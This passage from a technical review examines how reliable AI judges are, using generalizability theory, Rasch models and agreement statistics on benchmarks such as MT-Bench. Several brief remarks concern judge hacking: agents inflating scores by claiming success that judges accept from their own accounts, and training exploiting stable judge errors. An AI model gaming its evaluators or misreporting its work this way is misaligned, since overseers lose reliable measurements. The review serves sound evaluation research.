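The system-by-judge term, σ²(sj), is the tendency of a judge to favor or disfavor a particular system across questions. It has no I under it. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the other terms vanish, and the generalizability coefficient approaches

σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + σ²(sj))

The reliability of any single-judge benchmark has a ceiling, which was 0.600 for MT-Bench questions. A developer using thirty questions and three repeats would need 25 judges to reach 0.8, a conventional threshold.

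That number depends heavily on which judges are used. The nine included a deliberately weak model, an old one and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. With only the six current models, the MT-Bench ceiling rose to 0.798 and the requirement fell to five judges. With these six, the ceilings for the other three question sets ranged from 0.829 to 0.929, high enough for a single judge to pass the threshold given enough questions.

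The judges' instructions mattered about as much. Anand first used a generic rubric, then reran MT-Bench with the benchmark's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, questions and judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 and the number of judges needed for 0.8 fell from 18 to 3, at no extra cost per call.

Results also depend on which systems are compared. On MT-Bench, differences between systems accounted for 4.5% of the score variance in the full set, but only 2.8% among ten current frontier models. Successive versions of one model in training are likely to be even more alike, so a judge that reliably tells commercial systems apart may be unable to do the same for those versions.

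Anand also reanalyzed human ratings of news summaries and found AI judges more consistent than people. The ratio of rater-by-system disagreement to differences between systems was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges and 0.34 for experts. Song and colleagues found human raters more consistent than AI judges on essays. The two studies differ in task, models and object of measurement, so neither settles whether AI judges are generally more reliable than human ones.

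### Ratings and comparisons

Asking a judge to compare two answers instead of rating one changes the variance a great deal, but studies disagree on whether it rises or falls. Messing had three judges assess the political ideology of 150 items, first on a scale from 1 to 5 and then by comparing them in pairs.

| Source of variance | Ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 72.4% | 13.1% |
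| Judges' general tendencies | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Item-by-judge disagreement | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Changes from call to call, with other residual error | 9.1% | 31.4% |

The share of variance due to judges rose from under 15% to about half. Using one judge instead of three would have increased the variance of the average score by 23% with ratings and by 101% with pairwise comparisons.

In Anand's pairwise experiment, the judges barely disagreed. Four judges compared the answers of 12 systems with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions. The system-by-judge variance was about one-seventieth of the variance between systems, and the single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986. The sample was small, but even the lower bound of the 95% interval, 0.934, was above every ceiling measured with the nine-judge panel's ratings.

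The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Two judges can disagree about many individual comparisons and still agree that system A wins more often than system B, because their disagreements favor A on some questions and B on others. These disagreements cancel out when a system's win rate is averaged over questions. They don't cancel out when an optimizer picks one answer to one question, so Messing's result is a better guide for best-of-n, and probably for training.

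Comparisons also introduce position bias, which ratings of single answers don't have. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the gap was 25 points. Messing's judges instead favored the second option, choosing it about 81% of the time in a pilot and still 66% of the time in the main study, which balanced the order. The direction of the bias therefore has to be measured for each judge and task.

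### Prompt wording and repeat calls

Rewording the instructions made little difference on any task. In Messing's safety data, it contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, though the interaction between wording and judge contributed more. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a generalizability study, crossed language models with three prompting strategies, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that prompts and their interactions with models added little variance compared with other sources.

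Messing's wordings were mostly a language model's paraphrases of one instruction. They probably differed less than instructions written by different people would, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. Anand changed the rubric, the scale or the reference answers, which is a bigger change than rewording, and the effect was substantial.

Repeat noise is harder to summarize because its effect depends on how many calls are averaged. It hardly affects an average over a whole benchmark, which combines hundreds of calls. It can be substantial in single verdicts, as the 31.4% in the ideology comparisons suggests, although that figure includes other unexplained error. Repeating each call would reduce it, but the money is usually better spent elsewhere. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses a panel of three judges to grade answers to questions about office documents. There, new answers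 from the same model added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variation as new verdicts on the same answer. For every budget that Anand examined on MT-Bench, the best design called each judge once per answer and spent the rest of the budget on more judges and questions.

Repeat noise is also easy to miss. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeat calls returned an exact copy of an earlier reply, because the service that passed requests to the models had cached it. The judges looked perfectly consistent until Anand checked the reply IDs.

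### What a panel buys

The first extra judges bring most of the benefit. Song and colleagues found a clear gain from a second AI rater and very little from a third. In Messing's D study of the safety benchmark, moving from one judge and one wording to three of each cut the standard error by 49% and took nine times as many judge calls. Using all five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the single-judge, single-wording setup.

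These gains are in reliability, which ignores any error the judges share. To see what a panel does for accuracy, suppose that each judge's score is the truth plus an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges correlate at r. The sum of K errors has variance Kσ² from the judges individually and K(K−1)rσ² from the pairs. Dividing by K² gives the error variance of the average:

σ²(r + (1 − r)/K)

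The judges share the error in rσ², so adding judges does not reduce it. The rest is judge-specific error and repeat noise, which shrinks as the number of judges, K, grows. The table shows how much of a single judge's error variance remains.

| Correlation r | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 29% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 47% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 73% | 70% |
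| 0.95 | 97% | 96% | 95% |

Anand tested whether averaging k judges divides the system-by-judge variance by k and found that it does almost exactly, with a median ratio of 1.01 between observed and predicted values. This is consistent with the table because, without ground truth, the error variance that judges share, rσ², is counted as a difference between systems. Only the part that shrinks with averaging is measured as error.

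Measuring r requires ground truth. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, close to the value in the second row. Two judges that differed only in their training seed correlated more strongly, at 0.36 to 0.39, so using different models does add some independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Those nine are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 2.6.

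The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on the main data set. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On a second data set, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%, because a majority vote counts weaker judges as much as the best one. The correct answer in these data was the majority opinion of 100 people, who were often divided, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on the main data set.

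*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer, such as editing a file. Human annotators had checked all 1,019 attempts. Agreement between the top judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was about 0.71. On its own, this is weak evidence that the judges share errors. Two judges that are each right 90% of the time often agree because both are right, and their kappa on these attempts would still be about 0.6 if their errors were unrelated.

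The three best judges were each right almost 90% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time, but the vote beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point. At least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict for 99% of the attempts, but voting doesn't identify which judge is right.

The judges in Sun and colleagues' study also shared a bias toward leniency. They accepted failed attempts three times as often as they rejected successful ones, mostly because they relied on the agent's own account of what it had done. The formula above describes how errors scatter around their average, so it doesn't capture this bias, and adding more lenient judges to a panel doesn't remove it. An agent trained against such a panel could raise its score by claiming success more convincingly.

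Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less than using a panel. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) formed juries by sampling the same judge several times with increased randomness. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the errors of repeated votes correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and at 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. Nearly all of a Qwen3 judge's error was therefore stable, and training can exploit stable error. Predictions that assumed independent votes missed the juries' accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, and accounting for the correlation reduced this to 0.8. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent votes.

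Panels can improve accuracy. When Messing used a D study to decide how to allocate the calls on Chatbot Arena comparisons, agreement with human voters rose by 5.5 percentage points. How much a panel helps depends on r for the task, and the estimates so far vary widely.

### The missing study of debates

The judges in these variance studies evaluated single answers, pairs of answers, essays or records of an agent's actions, but not debates. Yang and colleagues did have judges debate each other over which answer was better. Weak judges changed their verdicts a great deal when paired with strong ones, and accuracy rose by up to 31.7 percentage points. The researchers did not record how often a reply was unreadable and the program filled in a default verdict, so deliberation may not explain the whole gain.

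In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven judges each presided over a debate tournament among the same four models, and six of them produced the same ranking. The seventh and weakest judge, Mistral 7B, could not tell the debaters apart. But the debaters ranged from Mistral Large to Mistral 7B, so the ranking was not hard to get right, and judges can agree on a ranking while disagreeing about many individual debates. The study did not separate the sources of variance, so it is unknown how much the judges disagreed about individual debates.

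Debates also have facets that single answers lack, such as speaking order, which can have a large effect. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Google's Gemma was right 77.0% of the time before reading the debate. Afterwards it was right 94.8% of the time if the argument for the correct statement came first, and 29.3% if it came second. Two other open models showed the same pattern less strongly. These debaters wrote their arguments at the same time. Earlier work on debaters who take turns had found a bias toward the second speaker, so an estimate from one debate format may not hold for another.

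The debaters also add variation, because the same two models can argue the same question well one time and badly the next. A G study of debates would therefore need to have the same debaters argue each question more than once, and to vary the speaking order where the format allows it.

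## Estimating severity and scale use with the many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates how harsh each judge is, whether it avoids the top score and whether it marks down long answers. A variance component gives only the amount of disagreement between judges across a whole panel. John Michael Linacre introduced the model in 1989 for exams scored by people, and several groups have recently fitted it to AI judges.

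### From ability and difficulty to severity

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of test answers with two parameters, the ability B of a person and the difficulty D of a question. If P is the probability of a correct answer, then

log(P/(1−P)) = B − D

P/(1−P) is the odds, and its natural logarithm is measured in logits. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Each further logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.72, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Half a logit raises a 50% chance to 62%, but a 95% chance only to 97%.

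When a judge decides whether to accept an answer, the judge's severity C also counts:

log(P/(1−P)) = B − D − C

Here B is the quality of the answer, D is the difficulty of the task or criterion, and P is the probability that the judge accepts. Suppose the quality is 1 and the difficulty is 0. If the judge's severity is +0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 and the judge accepts with probability 0.62. If the severity is −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5 and the probability rises to 0.82.

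Many judges give scores on a scale instead. For examinee n, item i, judge j and score k, Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) write

log(P_k / P_k−1) = B_n − D_i − C_j − F_k

The left-hand side compares the probability of each score with that of the score just below it. The threshold F_k is the difficulty of getting from a score of k−1 to k. Thresholds can be unevenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 need not mean the same as the step from 2 to 3. Generalizability theory averages the raw scores, which treats all steps as equal.

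The next table applies the formula to the same answer and the same two judges, on a scale from 0 to 3 with invented thresholds of −1, 0 and 1.

| Judge's severity | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 6% | 26% | 43% | 26% | 1.88 |
| −0.5 | 1% | 8% | 35% | 57% | 2.48 |

To fit the model, a program adjusts the values until the expected total score of every answer, item and judge matches the actual total. The predicted scores depend only on differences between the values, so they would be the same if every answer were one logit better and every judge one logit harsher. Analysts therefore usually set the average severity to zero. A judge with a severity of +0.5 is then half a logit harsher than the panel's average, which may itself be harsh or lenient.

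### What a judge's faults look like

A harsh judge has a high C. A judge with central tendency, who keeps to the middle of the scale, has widely spaced thresholds. We can detect this by estimating a separate set of thresholds for each judge. A judge with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1 gives a middling answer one of the two middle scores 73% of the time, compared with 95% for a judge with thresholds of −3, 0 and 3.

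Thresholds can also be out of order, which means at least one score is never the most likely for any answer. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found this when nine language models rated social media comments on ten survey items about hatefulness. The thresholds for the items on dehumanization, violence and genocide followed no consistent order. Yet the models agreed well on most items, including the violence item, where their agreement was 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect. An agreement statistic alone would not have shown that the five response options failed to work as five increasing levels.

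Erratic scoring shows up in two fit statistics, infit and outfit. Both use the gap between a judge's actual score and the score the Rasch model predicts. Outfit squares each gap, divides it by the variance the model predicts for that score, and averages the results. Infit divides the sum of the squared gaps by the sum of the predicted variances, so near-certain verdicts count for less. Suppose a judge rejects an answer that had a 95% chance of acceptance under the model. That verdict contributes 0.95²/(0.95 × 0.05), or 19, to the outfit average. If the judge's other nineteen verdicts are on answers with a 50% chance of acceptance, this one verdict raises outfit from 1 to 1.9 but infit only to about 1.2.

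Fit values near 1 are normal. Higher values mean that the judge is less predictable than the model expects, and low values can be a sign of central tendency. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) accepts values from 0.7 to 1.3, but other researchers use limits as wide as 0.5 to 1.5 or as narrow as 0.8 to 1.2. A high value can come from either repeat noise or judge-specific error, and repeat calls are needed to distinguish the two.

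Halo is the tendency for one impression to affect scores that should be separate, as when an essay gets a high mark for accuracy because it is elegantly written. It appears as a correlation between the gaps for different criteria after the model has allowed for overall quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* found correlations from 0.15 to 0.49 across twelve AI judges of essays. Asking for each criterion in a separate call lowered the median among the cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16. The first analysis suggested that the AI judges had at least as much halo as trained people, but this finding did not hold when both groups scored the same essays on the same criteria.

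To catch a judge that is harsher to one kind of text, analysts add an interaction term I for each pair of judge j and category g:

log(P_k / P_k−1) = B_n − D_i − C_j − I_jg − F_k

A judge with a general severity of 0.2 and an interaction of 0.6 for long answers treats those answers with a severity of 0.8. The interaction term is the most relevant to judge hacking because it can capture errors that follow a pattern. But the analyst has to name the categories beforehand. If nobody thinks to test for numbered lists, a judge's dislike of them will remain in the unexplained differences between actual and predicted scores.

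### Linking the judges

The model can tell a harsh judge from a weak batch of answers only if the judges' work overlaps. Linacre and colleagues warn against having each judge mark a different exam item for every candidate, because the model then couldn't tell a harsh judge from a hard item. The judges don't all have to score every answer. If judges A and B both score some answers, and B and C both score others, the model can compare A with C through B.

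Their own data came from an exam for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen judges marked 287 candidates on fifteen items. Only one judge marked each performance on an item, but the judges rotated so that three of them, in varying combinations, marked each candidate. Their severities ranged from −0.35 to +0.51 logits. After adjustment for severity, one candidate with 25 points out of 45 ranked slightly ahead of another with 33, because the first had harsher judges.

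The same correction can change which AI system looks best. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalyzed 6,312 ratings from an OpenAI study. Fifteen trained people had scored news summaries from nineteen sources, including models, human writers and an extract of each article's first three sentences. Among the models, T5, which had no training on human feedback, had the highest raw average. After the correction for severity and scale use, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of T5 and of the human-written summaries. The raters of the new top model had been severe, and one had kept to the middle of the scale.

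The evidence that the raters differed is stronger than the evidence for the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source of summaries because they could not estimate a single model for all the sources, and separate fits may not share a zero point. They also had no ground truth to show which ranking was right, and they call the work a proof of concept.

Overlap is easier to arrange with AI judges, since every judge can score every answer. The harder problem is keeping the scale constant when a provider updates or withdraws a model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A developer who made that switch during a training run could mistake the lower scores for a collapse in quality. Scoring the same twenty essays with both versions was enough to detect four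 of the five version changes in the study, with statistical power of at least 86%. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about a hundred essays.

### How severe AI judges are

*LLM Judges as Raters* is the largest of these studies, and its author registered the hypotheses before collecting the data. Twelve models each scored 977 essays three times. The essays were written in Portuguese as practice for Brazil's national high school exam. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Yet the models' correlations with the human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity.

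On English essays, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. A range over eleven models is naturally wider than a gap between two people, but the models' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large.

Eleven of the twelve models marked the Portuguese essays more harshly than the human markers did. This was detectable only because the analysis used the human marks as its zero point. If it had used the models' own average, their order and spread would have been the same, but the panel's overall harshness would have been hidden. The human marks are an imperfect reference point because they came from online correction services that did not identify the markers.

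In the study by Jiao and colleagues, ten models and two certified human raters scored 120 essays by thirty learners of Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. The more lenient human had a severity of −0.81 logits and an average score of 3.9. The harshest model, Gemini 2.0, had a severity of +1.25 logits and an average score of 2.5. The other human, at −0.20 logits, was harsher than only two of the ten models.

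Both human raters had infit values of about 0.6, which Jiao and colleagues read as possible central tendency. The low values could also arise because the model estimates the expected noise from all twelve raters, so two careful people will look too predictable if the ten AI raters are noisier. When the raters scored separate traits, the human raters' values rose to 0.73 and 0.83, within the limits.

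The journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), warns that the sample is too small to rank the models, which are also out of date. AI judges are not always harsher or more lenient than people. In *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis of student writing (not the padding study with the same main title), the model was about as severe as the human expert.

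Severity matters most for decisions that depend on a fixed standard. With a pass mark of 600 on the Portuguese essays, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays even though the human marks passed them. After a correction based on a hundred human-marked essays, that share fell to 10%, but another 16% now passed even though the human marks failed them.

In best-of-n selection with a single judge, severity largely cancels out, but it can still affect how well the judge separates the candidates. Suppose two answers have qualities of 1 and 2. A judge with severity 1.5 accepts the first 38% of the time and the second 62% of the time. A very lenient judge, with severity −3, accepts them 98% and 99% of the time, so even eight votes will rarely show which answer is better.

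A judge's severity can also depend on what it is judging. Jiao and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to each trait separately and found that DeepSeek V3 was 0.30 logits more lenient than the average rater on whether a text completed the task, but 0.54 logits harsher on language use. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the language models scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below, which compressed the range of scores. Part of that pattern is a statistical artifact, because some essays received the highest human marks partly by luck. When a second human rater was used as a check, the compression remained on two of four sets of English essays, was absent on the third and was reversed on the fourth. Where compression is real, it could hurt best-of-n, which has to choose among the strongest answers.

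Correcting for severity leaves most of the error. Subtracting each judge's mean offset, estimated from a hundred human-marked essays, reduced the average judge's typical error from 191 points to 160. Much of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting a constant can't remove.

### Judges that respond more or less sharply to quality

The Rasch model assumes that all judges respond equally sharply to differences in quality. The graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, drops this assumption. It gives the probability of a score of k or higher as

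P(score ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, and b_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or higher. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality. If an answer is one unit above b_k, a judge with a discrimination of 2 gives it a score of k or higher 88% of the time, while a judge with a discrimination of 0.5 does so 62% of the time.

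Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted this model to seven AI judges, one at a time. They treated four versions of the prompt as the raters: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They first checked whether answers with the same score were about equally similar in quality under each version. Their second check was marginal reliability, the share of variance in the quality estimates that is not due to uncertainty about them. No judge passed both checks on every criterion.

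In Choi and colleagues' results for images, every judge had a marginal reliability between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlation between the judges' scores and human scores was close to zero. They conclude that the judges may have been evaluating something other than what people evaluate. Marginal reliability can still be high in this case because θ comes from a single judge's scores, so it includes that judge's consistent errors. In generalizability theory's terms, marginal reliability here is a coefficient for a fixed judge.

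The choice of scale also affects marginal reliability, which rose from 0.57 on a three-point scale to 0.95 on a five-point scale when GPT-4o rated the naturalness of dialogues. The finer scale recorded more of GPT-4o's preferences, but that is not evidence that the preferences were right.

### A version for debate verdicts

No published study appears to have fitted a many-facet Rasch model to verdicts on AI debates. A simple version, for the probability P that judge j accepts answer a after critic c has attacked it, could be

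log(P/(1−P)) = Q_a − K_c − C_j + s×O + w×L

Q is the quality of the answer as the proposer defends it, K is the strength of the critic, and C is the severity of the judge. O is +1 if the proposer speaks last and −1 if the critic does, so s is the advantage of speaking last. L is the logarithm of the proposer's word count divided by the critic's, and w is the effect of length.

Suppose that Q is 1, K is 0.4, C is 0.2, s is 0.3 and w is 0.5. If both sides write the same amount, the judge accepts the answer 67% of the time when the proposer speaks last and 52% when the critic does. If the proposer speaks last and writes twice as much as the critic, the judge accepts it 74% of the time. Estimating s and w separately for each judge would show which judges are easiest to sway with length or position.

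Experimenters would have to plan data collection so that several critics attack each answer, each critic attacks several answers, and the judges evaluate overlapping sets of debates. They can randomize speaking order, but to isolate the effect of length they would have to lengthen arguments without improving them.

When one model is trained in both roles, the proposer and critic change together, so a rising acceptance rate could mean that the proposer has improved or that the critic has got worse. Debates between versions saved at different points in training would link the two scales. Even then, Q would measure how persuasive an answer is to these judges, and checking whether correct answers are more persuasive would require reference answers.

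The closest existing work models comparisons without debate. *AGORA* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference in their quality, and multiplies that difference by a discrimination parameter for each judge. Its comparisons come from ratings of single items, so it has no critic or speaking order. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that earlier Rasch-style studies of AI benchmarks covered only questions with a right or wrong answer, which involve no rater. It adds terms for the rater.

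### Repeated votes as evidence

The many-facet Rasch model treats every rating as independent evidence about quality. In the binary model, a verdict contributes P(1−P) units of information, which is 0.25 when both verdicts are equally likely. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so eight such verdicts give a standard error of 0.71 logits and 800 give 0.07. If all 800 come from one judge, 0.07 is far too small, because every verdict contains that judge's stable error.

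Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, identified a similar problem in school exams. As more raters mark the same few answers, the Rasch model's estimate of a student's ability appears to grow more precise without limit, even though the student has answered no more questions. In the same way, 800 votes on one debate can establish how convincing that debate was, but not how well the same debater will argue the next one.

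The hierarchical rater model splits rating into two stages. In the first, the student's ability and the item's difficulty determine an "ideal rating" for the answer. In the second, each rater reports that rating with some bias and random variation. Adding raters makes the ideal rating more certain, but reducing the remaining uncertainty about the student's ability requires more items.

For ideal rating ξ, the probability that rater r gives score k is proportional to

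exp(−(k − ξ − φ_r)² / (2ψ_r²))

where φ is the rater's bias and ψ the rater's variability. In a Florida mathematics test, one rater had a bias of about −0.25 and a variability of 0.72. On an item scored from 0 to 4, such a rater gives an answer that deserves a 2 the right score about 52% of the time and a 1 about 32% of the time. Other raters on the same test were almost perfectly consistent, with variabilities near 0.05.

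Patz and colleagues also simulated 500 students, five items and three raters. The standard model's 95% intervals missed most of the true item difficulties, while the hierarchical model's intervals contained all of them. Because they generated the data from the hierarchical model, the simulation shows how badly the standard model's intervals can miss when ratings depend on each other in this way, but it doesn't measure how often ratings do.

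Standard errors that are too small also inflate separation reliability, the Rasch counterpart of the generalizability coefficient. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses separation reliability to check whether Rasch models of human and AI raters can distinguish between summaries. The inflation would be worst for a developer who calls one judge many times. The hierarchical model doesn't fully solve this problem, because its basic form treats ratings as independent once the ideal rating is known. To handle repeat calls to one judge, it would need another term for that judge's stable reaction to the particular debate.

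### Choosing between the two methods

Generalizability theory already has a term for judges' disagreement about particular debates, the debate-by-judge component. *LLM Judges as Raters* applied both generalizability theory and the Rasch model to the Portuguese essays. Differences in the judges' general severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, disagreement about particular essays for 14.3%, and repeat noise for 7.8%. Of these three, the basic Rasch model has a parameter only for severity, and the other two appear together as unexplained variation.

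A G study is therefore the better first step for a developer worried about judge hacking, because it isolates judge-specific error. The Rasch model is more useful once the developer knows this error is large and wants to find its source. Interaction terms can test whether one judge is lenient on long answers or harsh on a certain subject, and thresholds can show that a judge uses only half the scale. The model also handles incomplete data better, such as human labels where different people have rated different outputs and the scores need adjusting before comparison.

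*Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, from Winsteps, the publisher of the main software for these models, makes a similar distinction. The Rasch model treats raters as independent experts with their own standards, and most of its serious users work in medicine, where passing or failing can decide a person's career. Large essay exams instead need raters who score interchangeably, like machines, and generalizability theory can check whether the random variation between them is small enough.

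Neither method can detect shared error from the scores alone. Suppose every judge adds b logits to an answer because it sounds confident. The quality term becomes B + b, so the model predicts exactly the scores that a better answer would get without the bias. The fit statistics do not change, and an interaction term for confident answers stays at zero, because no judge differs from the others. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, criticize agreement statistics because raters can be highly consistent while sharing a bias. Raters who fit a Rasch model perfectly can also share a bias. The hierarchical model's ideal rating can contain the shared bias too, because it is, as Patz and colleagues describe it, essentially a consensus among the raters.

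Anchoring the scale to human ratings can expose some of this error. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the quality of the comments and the difficulty of the survey items at values estimated from human annotators, then fitted the AI raters to that scale. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, meaning less likely to call a comment hateful. A shift common to all the models would not have appeared if the scale's zero point had been set from their own ratings. However, this comparison measures only departures from human opinion, so a developer who wants to know whether the judges are right about a mathematics problem still needs the correct answer.

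## Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Developers usually check an AI judge by collecting human verdicts on some answers and reporting how often the judge agrees with them, which is simpler than a G study or a Rasch model. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers with this check and several others, using three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments. Judges that did well on one measure often did badly on another.

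### Agreement and chance

Percent agreement counts lucky matches as successes. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two raters who each use one of two labels 95% of the time. Even if they label at random, they will both pick the common label in 90.25% of cases and the rare one in 0.25%, so they will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

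If the two raters actually agree 93% of the time, their kappa is only 0.025/0.095, or 0.26.

On MT-Bench, where the labels record which of two answers people preferred, Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance explains only part of this gap. With the three labels "A", "B" and "tie", Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one in three, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out and kappa appears to include.

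Kappa also depends on the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench but 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

A low kappa on MT-Bench may be due to the labels as much as the judge. In the part of MT-Bench that Haldar and Hockenmaier used, people agreed with each other 83% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was only 0.48. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, warn that human labels of text quality often rest on vague instructions. They looked at three papers that tested AI judges against the same human ratings of summaries. One adapted the original definition of fluency, one used its own and one gave the judge no definition, so it is unclear what the judges'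 agreement with the human ratings meant.

### Repeat consistency

Measuring repeat consistency requires no human labels, because it only compares a judge's verdicts with its own earlier ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs on MT-Bench. It also had the strongest position bias, favoring one position 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, it changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs when the order was reversed.

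Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy, although some consistent judges, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also accurate. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B again had the highest alpha between runs (0.979), but its kappa with the correct answers was 0.29. MiniMax M2.7 was among the less consistent judges, with an alpha of 0.878, but its kappa was 0.72.

The average alpha in Norman and colleagues' study was 0.94, but Haldar and Hockenmaier found much worse repeat consistency on the same benchmark. They ran three open-weight judges three times each on 761 MT-Bench comparisons, and alpha between runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3 32B. Even Qwen, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the comparisons.

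Both results can be true because the studies used different models and settings. Norman and colleagues set the temperature to zero and turned off or limited step-by-step reasoning in models that have it. Haldar and Hockenmaier used a temperature of 0.6, and two of their judges were reasoning models, which can produce different reasoning on each run. Neither study tested how much each difference contributed.

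A judge's measured consistency also depends on which answers it compares. *The Coin Flip Judge?* deliberately used pairs of answers that were close in quality. Its two judges departed from their own majority verdicts more than 13% of the time on average, but on half the questions one did so no more than 4% of the time and the other no more than 6%. A few very close pairs produced most of the noise. On average, it took 11 votes for a majority to match the judge's 50-vote verdict 95% of the time, and even the 50-vote verdict could be wrong.

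Turning off a judge's random sampling makes its verdicts more consistent, though not always identical. When Haldar and Hockenmaier did this on a test of whether summaries were factually consistent with their source, accuracy did not improve. Qwen 3 scored 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% on a typical run with sampling and 80.6% when they took the majority of three such runs. (These figures average the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries.)

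With sampling turned off, an AI judge mostly repeats a single verdict on a close case, even though its uncertainty remains. An error that would have averaged out over repeated sampled runs can then become a stable error specific to that judge.

### Internal consistency

Developers have also borrowed internal consistency from school testing. Suppose a judge marks each answer against a checklist of ten points. If answers that make one point tend to make the others as well, the checklist is internally consistent. The Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, measures this for yes-or-no verdicts:

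KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp_j(1 − p_j)/s²)

K is the number of points on the checklist, p_j is the share of answers credited with point j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the points are unrelated, s² is the sum of the separate variances, p_j(1 − p_j), and the coefficient is zero. If they tend to occur together, the totals vary more and the coefficient rises towards 1.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether KR-20 measures the judge. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, choosing which checklist points each would contain, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of its replies were readable. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, although the judge got 4.72% of the individual points wrong.

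Even a perfect judge would score only 0.52 here because Zhu had chosen the points for each answer at random, so whether an answer included one point did little to predict whether it included the others. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of including each point, and 0.68 when some answers included very few points and others nearly all. A judge with a 20% error rate on a varied set of answers scored slightly higher than one with a 10% error rate on a less varied set.

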